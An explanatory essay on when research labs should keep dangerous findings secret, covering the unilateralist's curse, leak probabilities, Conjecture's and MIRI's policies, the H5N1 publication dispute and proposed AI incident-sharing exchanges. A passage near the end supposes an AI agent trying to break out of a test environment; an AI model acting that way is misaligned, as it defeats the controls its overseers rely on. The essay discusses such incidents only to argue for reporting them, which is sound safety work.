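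Suppose ten laboratories have found the same dangerous method, and publishing it would do more harm than good. All ten want to do the right thing, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that the method is safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

Philosophers use the term "unilateralist's curse" for the problem that arises when any one of several people can act alone. The outcome then depends on whoever is most optimistic about acting, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly wrong, even if nobody is reckless or malicious.

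Requiring every laboratory to agree before publication stops a single laboratory from publishing harmful information by mistake, but it also lets a single laboratory mistakenly block a beneficial publication. The table keeps the ten laboratories and adds a second case, in which publication would be beneficial and each laboratory has the same 5% chance of error, this time by wrongly opposing it.

| Rule | Chance of publishing something harmful | Chance of blocking something beneficial |
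|---|---|---|
| Any one laboratory may publish | About 40% | Almost zero |
| More than half must agree | About 1 in 360,000 | About 1 in 16,000 |
| All ten must agree | Almost zero | About 40% |

Conjecture's requirement that every project member approve publication lets the most cautious member block it. That may be the right choice if a harmful release would be much worse than a missed opportunity, but releasing anything becomes harder as the project grows.

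Majority voting works very well in the table, partly because the example assumes that the laboratories' mistakes are independent. Voting also requires the laboratories to know about one another, so one that has told nobody about its discovery can't take part. A private channel such as the Forum's could help, because members can discuss a dangerous capability there before any of them describes it in public.

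A laboratory with nobody to consult can still learn something from other groups' silence. If several competent groups have probably made the same discovery and none has published it, they may have had a good reason to withhold it. Their silence is only weak evidence of that, because they may instead have missed the discovery or thought it boring.

Leaks follow the same arithmetic, even if nobody misjudges the danger. That is how a 1% risk at each of fifty organisations became a risk of about 40% for a limited release as a whole. Conjecture used a similar calculation to explain why it didn't share every secret with the whole company. For thirty people, it gave these figures:

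| Chance that each person keeps every secret | Chance that all thirty do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

Real risks aren't independent, so if fifty recipients each have a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak could be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It would be 1% if they all leaked in exactly the same circumstances, such as a break-in at a shared server, and 50% if no two could ever both leak, because their chances would then add up.

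Laboratories' judgements are also correlated. Ten laboratories whose staff read the same papers and studied under the same professors will often make the same mistake. That makes it less likely that exactly one of them errs but more likely that most do, which would make a majority vote less reliable than it appears in the table.

Each party's chance of disclosing the information also changes with circumstances. A laboratory that expects a rival to publish next week may rush to publish first, and a person who knows that forty-nine others have a file may guard it less carefully. The arithmetic is a good reason to keep recipient lists short, but it does not reliably predict whether a particular secret will leak.

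Conjecture tried to limit the damage from leaks by giving each secret project its own list of people allowed to know about it, so a careless person could reveal only the projects they knew about. It preferred a few large secrets to many small ones because people find it hard to remember a hundred separate sets of rules, but this means some harmless information stays secret too. The policy was meant to prevent careless leaks, and Conjecture had separate security rules to deal with spies.

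### The bird flu papers

In 2011 and 2012, a dispute about bird flu tested whether scientists could find a middle ground between secrecy and publication. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to publish their work in *Science* and *Nature*.

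The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the government on research that someone could misuse, asked for the papers to leave out details that would help people repeat the experiments. The full versions were supposed to go only to people who needed them, such as scientists watching for the same mutations in wild birds.

No system existed for sending the withheld details to selected laboratories. Someone would have had to decide which of the world's flu laboratories qualified, which country's law applied and what would happen if a laboratory passed the details on. Countries with outbreaks had been giving virus samples to foreign researchers, so they had reason to resent an American list of who could read the results. Export law was another obstacle. Under the current US definition, a paper that recipients can't share isn't published, so sending it to a foreign laboratory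 could require a licence.

Officials failed to build the restricted channel. Partnership on AI recounts that the board reversed its advice after receiving a revised manuscript. Both papers appeared in full in 2012. Because of the reversal, nobody found out whether the journals would have followed the original, non-binding advice.

The Dutch government insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal. Fouchier argued that basic scientific research was exempt, but he applied under protest and received the licence. The current US rule on manuscripts sent to reviewers is almost the reverse, so the same email could count as an export under one country's rules and as publication under another's.

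Redaction creates two versions of a paper, a redacted one to publish and a full one to share privately. The full version is useless unless someone has already arranged who will receive it, who will run the sharing system and which laws allow it. The board asked for redaction first and left those arrangements for later, when the papers were already waiting and flu researchers wanted the data. The case better supports making these arrangements in advance than the broader conclusion, sometimes drawn from it, that no middle ground is workable.

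Managed access has worked better in biology where institutions set it up in advance. The US National Institutes of Health runs dbGaP, a database of genetic and medical records from research volunteers. Scientists can see individual records only after a committee approves their request, and they must agree not to pass the records on. These restrictions are meant to protect volunteers' privacy, not to keep dangerous knowledge from attackers, and a leak would probably do less harm than a leak of instructions for a pandemic virus. But the database shows that scientists will accept restrictions if there is a clear way to apply.

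Managed access is easier to enforce for a hosted model than for a paper, because a developer can close a user's account, whereas a flu researcher who has read a paper still knows what it described.

### Who checks a secret?

People who keep a result private may be wrong about whether it is true or whether it is dangerous. MIRI expected to get less useful feedback from outside researchers and to find it harder to attract staff and donors, because they would see less of its work. It called these drawbacks substantial and expected to face most of them in full.

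A few outsiders can check a result without making it public. The biosecurity board's members worked from the manuscripts and changed their advice. An organisation that showed its work to nobody would have had less chance to reconsider. Conjecture's outside advisers could play a similar role, but the candidates it listed were all prominent in AI safety. They would be well placed to notice a danger, though perhaps less likely to think that the whole field was exaggerating it. Partnership on AI's panel of experts from different fields would be better at spotting such exaggeration.

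Secrecy can also protect a company's reputation or profits. To address this, Conjecture stated that its policy covers only information that could speed up the development of powerful AI, not anything that might embarrass the company. The rule is sensible, but the chief executive applies it, and outsiders can't see what he has classified.

Partnership on AI admits that it is hard to tell whether a company has withheld part of its research for safety or to protect valuable technology. It suggests that authors could disclose any edits their employer made to a paper, though it isn't sure how anyone would enforce this.

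Whether the company warns its rivals in private may be better evidence of its motives. A company that cares mainly about its image won't want competitors to know about its flaws, and one that cares mainly about its lead won't want to help them fix theirs. The Forum's agreement is therefore some evidence that its members share information for safety reasons, though it doesn't show what they still withhold. Non-disclosure agreements that stop the finder of a jailbreak from warning other developers are harder to justify on safety grounds.

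The Forum would keep some information from regulators because it thinks companies will share less if everything they tell one another also triggers a legal duty to report to the government. It favors voluntary sharing for near misses and early warnings, and formal reports for serious incidents. This is reasonable if the law defines serious incidents well, but if the definition is too narrow, six large companies could all know about a danger that neither the public nor any regulator has heard of.

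The last drawback of withholding information is that defenders can't prepare for a problem they don't know about. MIRI acknowledged that the longer it waited to publish, the less time others would have to build on its results, and the more likely they were to waste effort rediscovering them. Private sharing reduces this harm only for the people who receive the information. A hospital that isn't a client of a security firm that received an AMBER warning may not hear about it until weeks after the attacks have ended.

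Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* describes an August 2026 proposal by a group of more than 120 technology organisations for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses to the exchange in confidence, and it would notify any organisations affected. Where appropriate, it could then publish tests, detection rules and advice that anyone could use. No single company would control the exchange's findings.

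For example, an AI agent might try to break out of a test environment and fail. The company that ran the test would have little reason to announce this, and there would be no software flaw to patch. Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in the article, thinks such near misses would be the most valuable reports, because other organisations may run similar systems. The exchange could publish a test for the same behaviour without naming the company.

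This works well if the lesson doesn't reveal the method. A rule that blocks one suspicious internet address reveals very little, but a rule that detects a new kind of jailbreak may have to describe the jailbreak. The exchange would then have to send the rule privately to the companies that need it, and make the same four decisions as everyone else.

It is hard to tell whether any of these policies has prevented harm. If a secret never gets out, the policy may have worked, or nobody may have looked for it. But an organisation can publish some evidence without revealing its secrets. The Forum could report how many warnings its members exchanged in a year, how many led to a fix and how long the fixes took. Its updates from February and May 2026 contain none of these figures.
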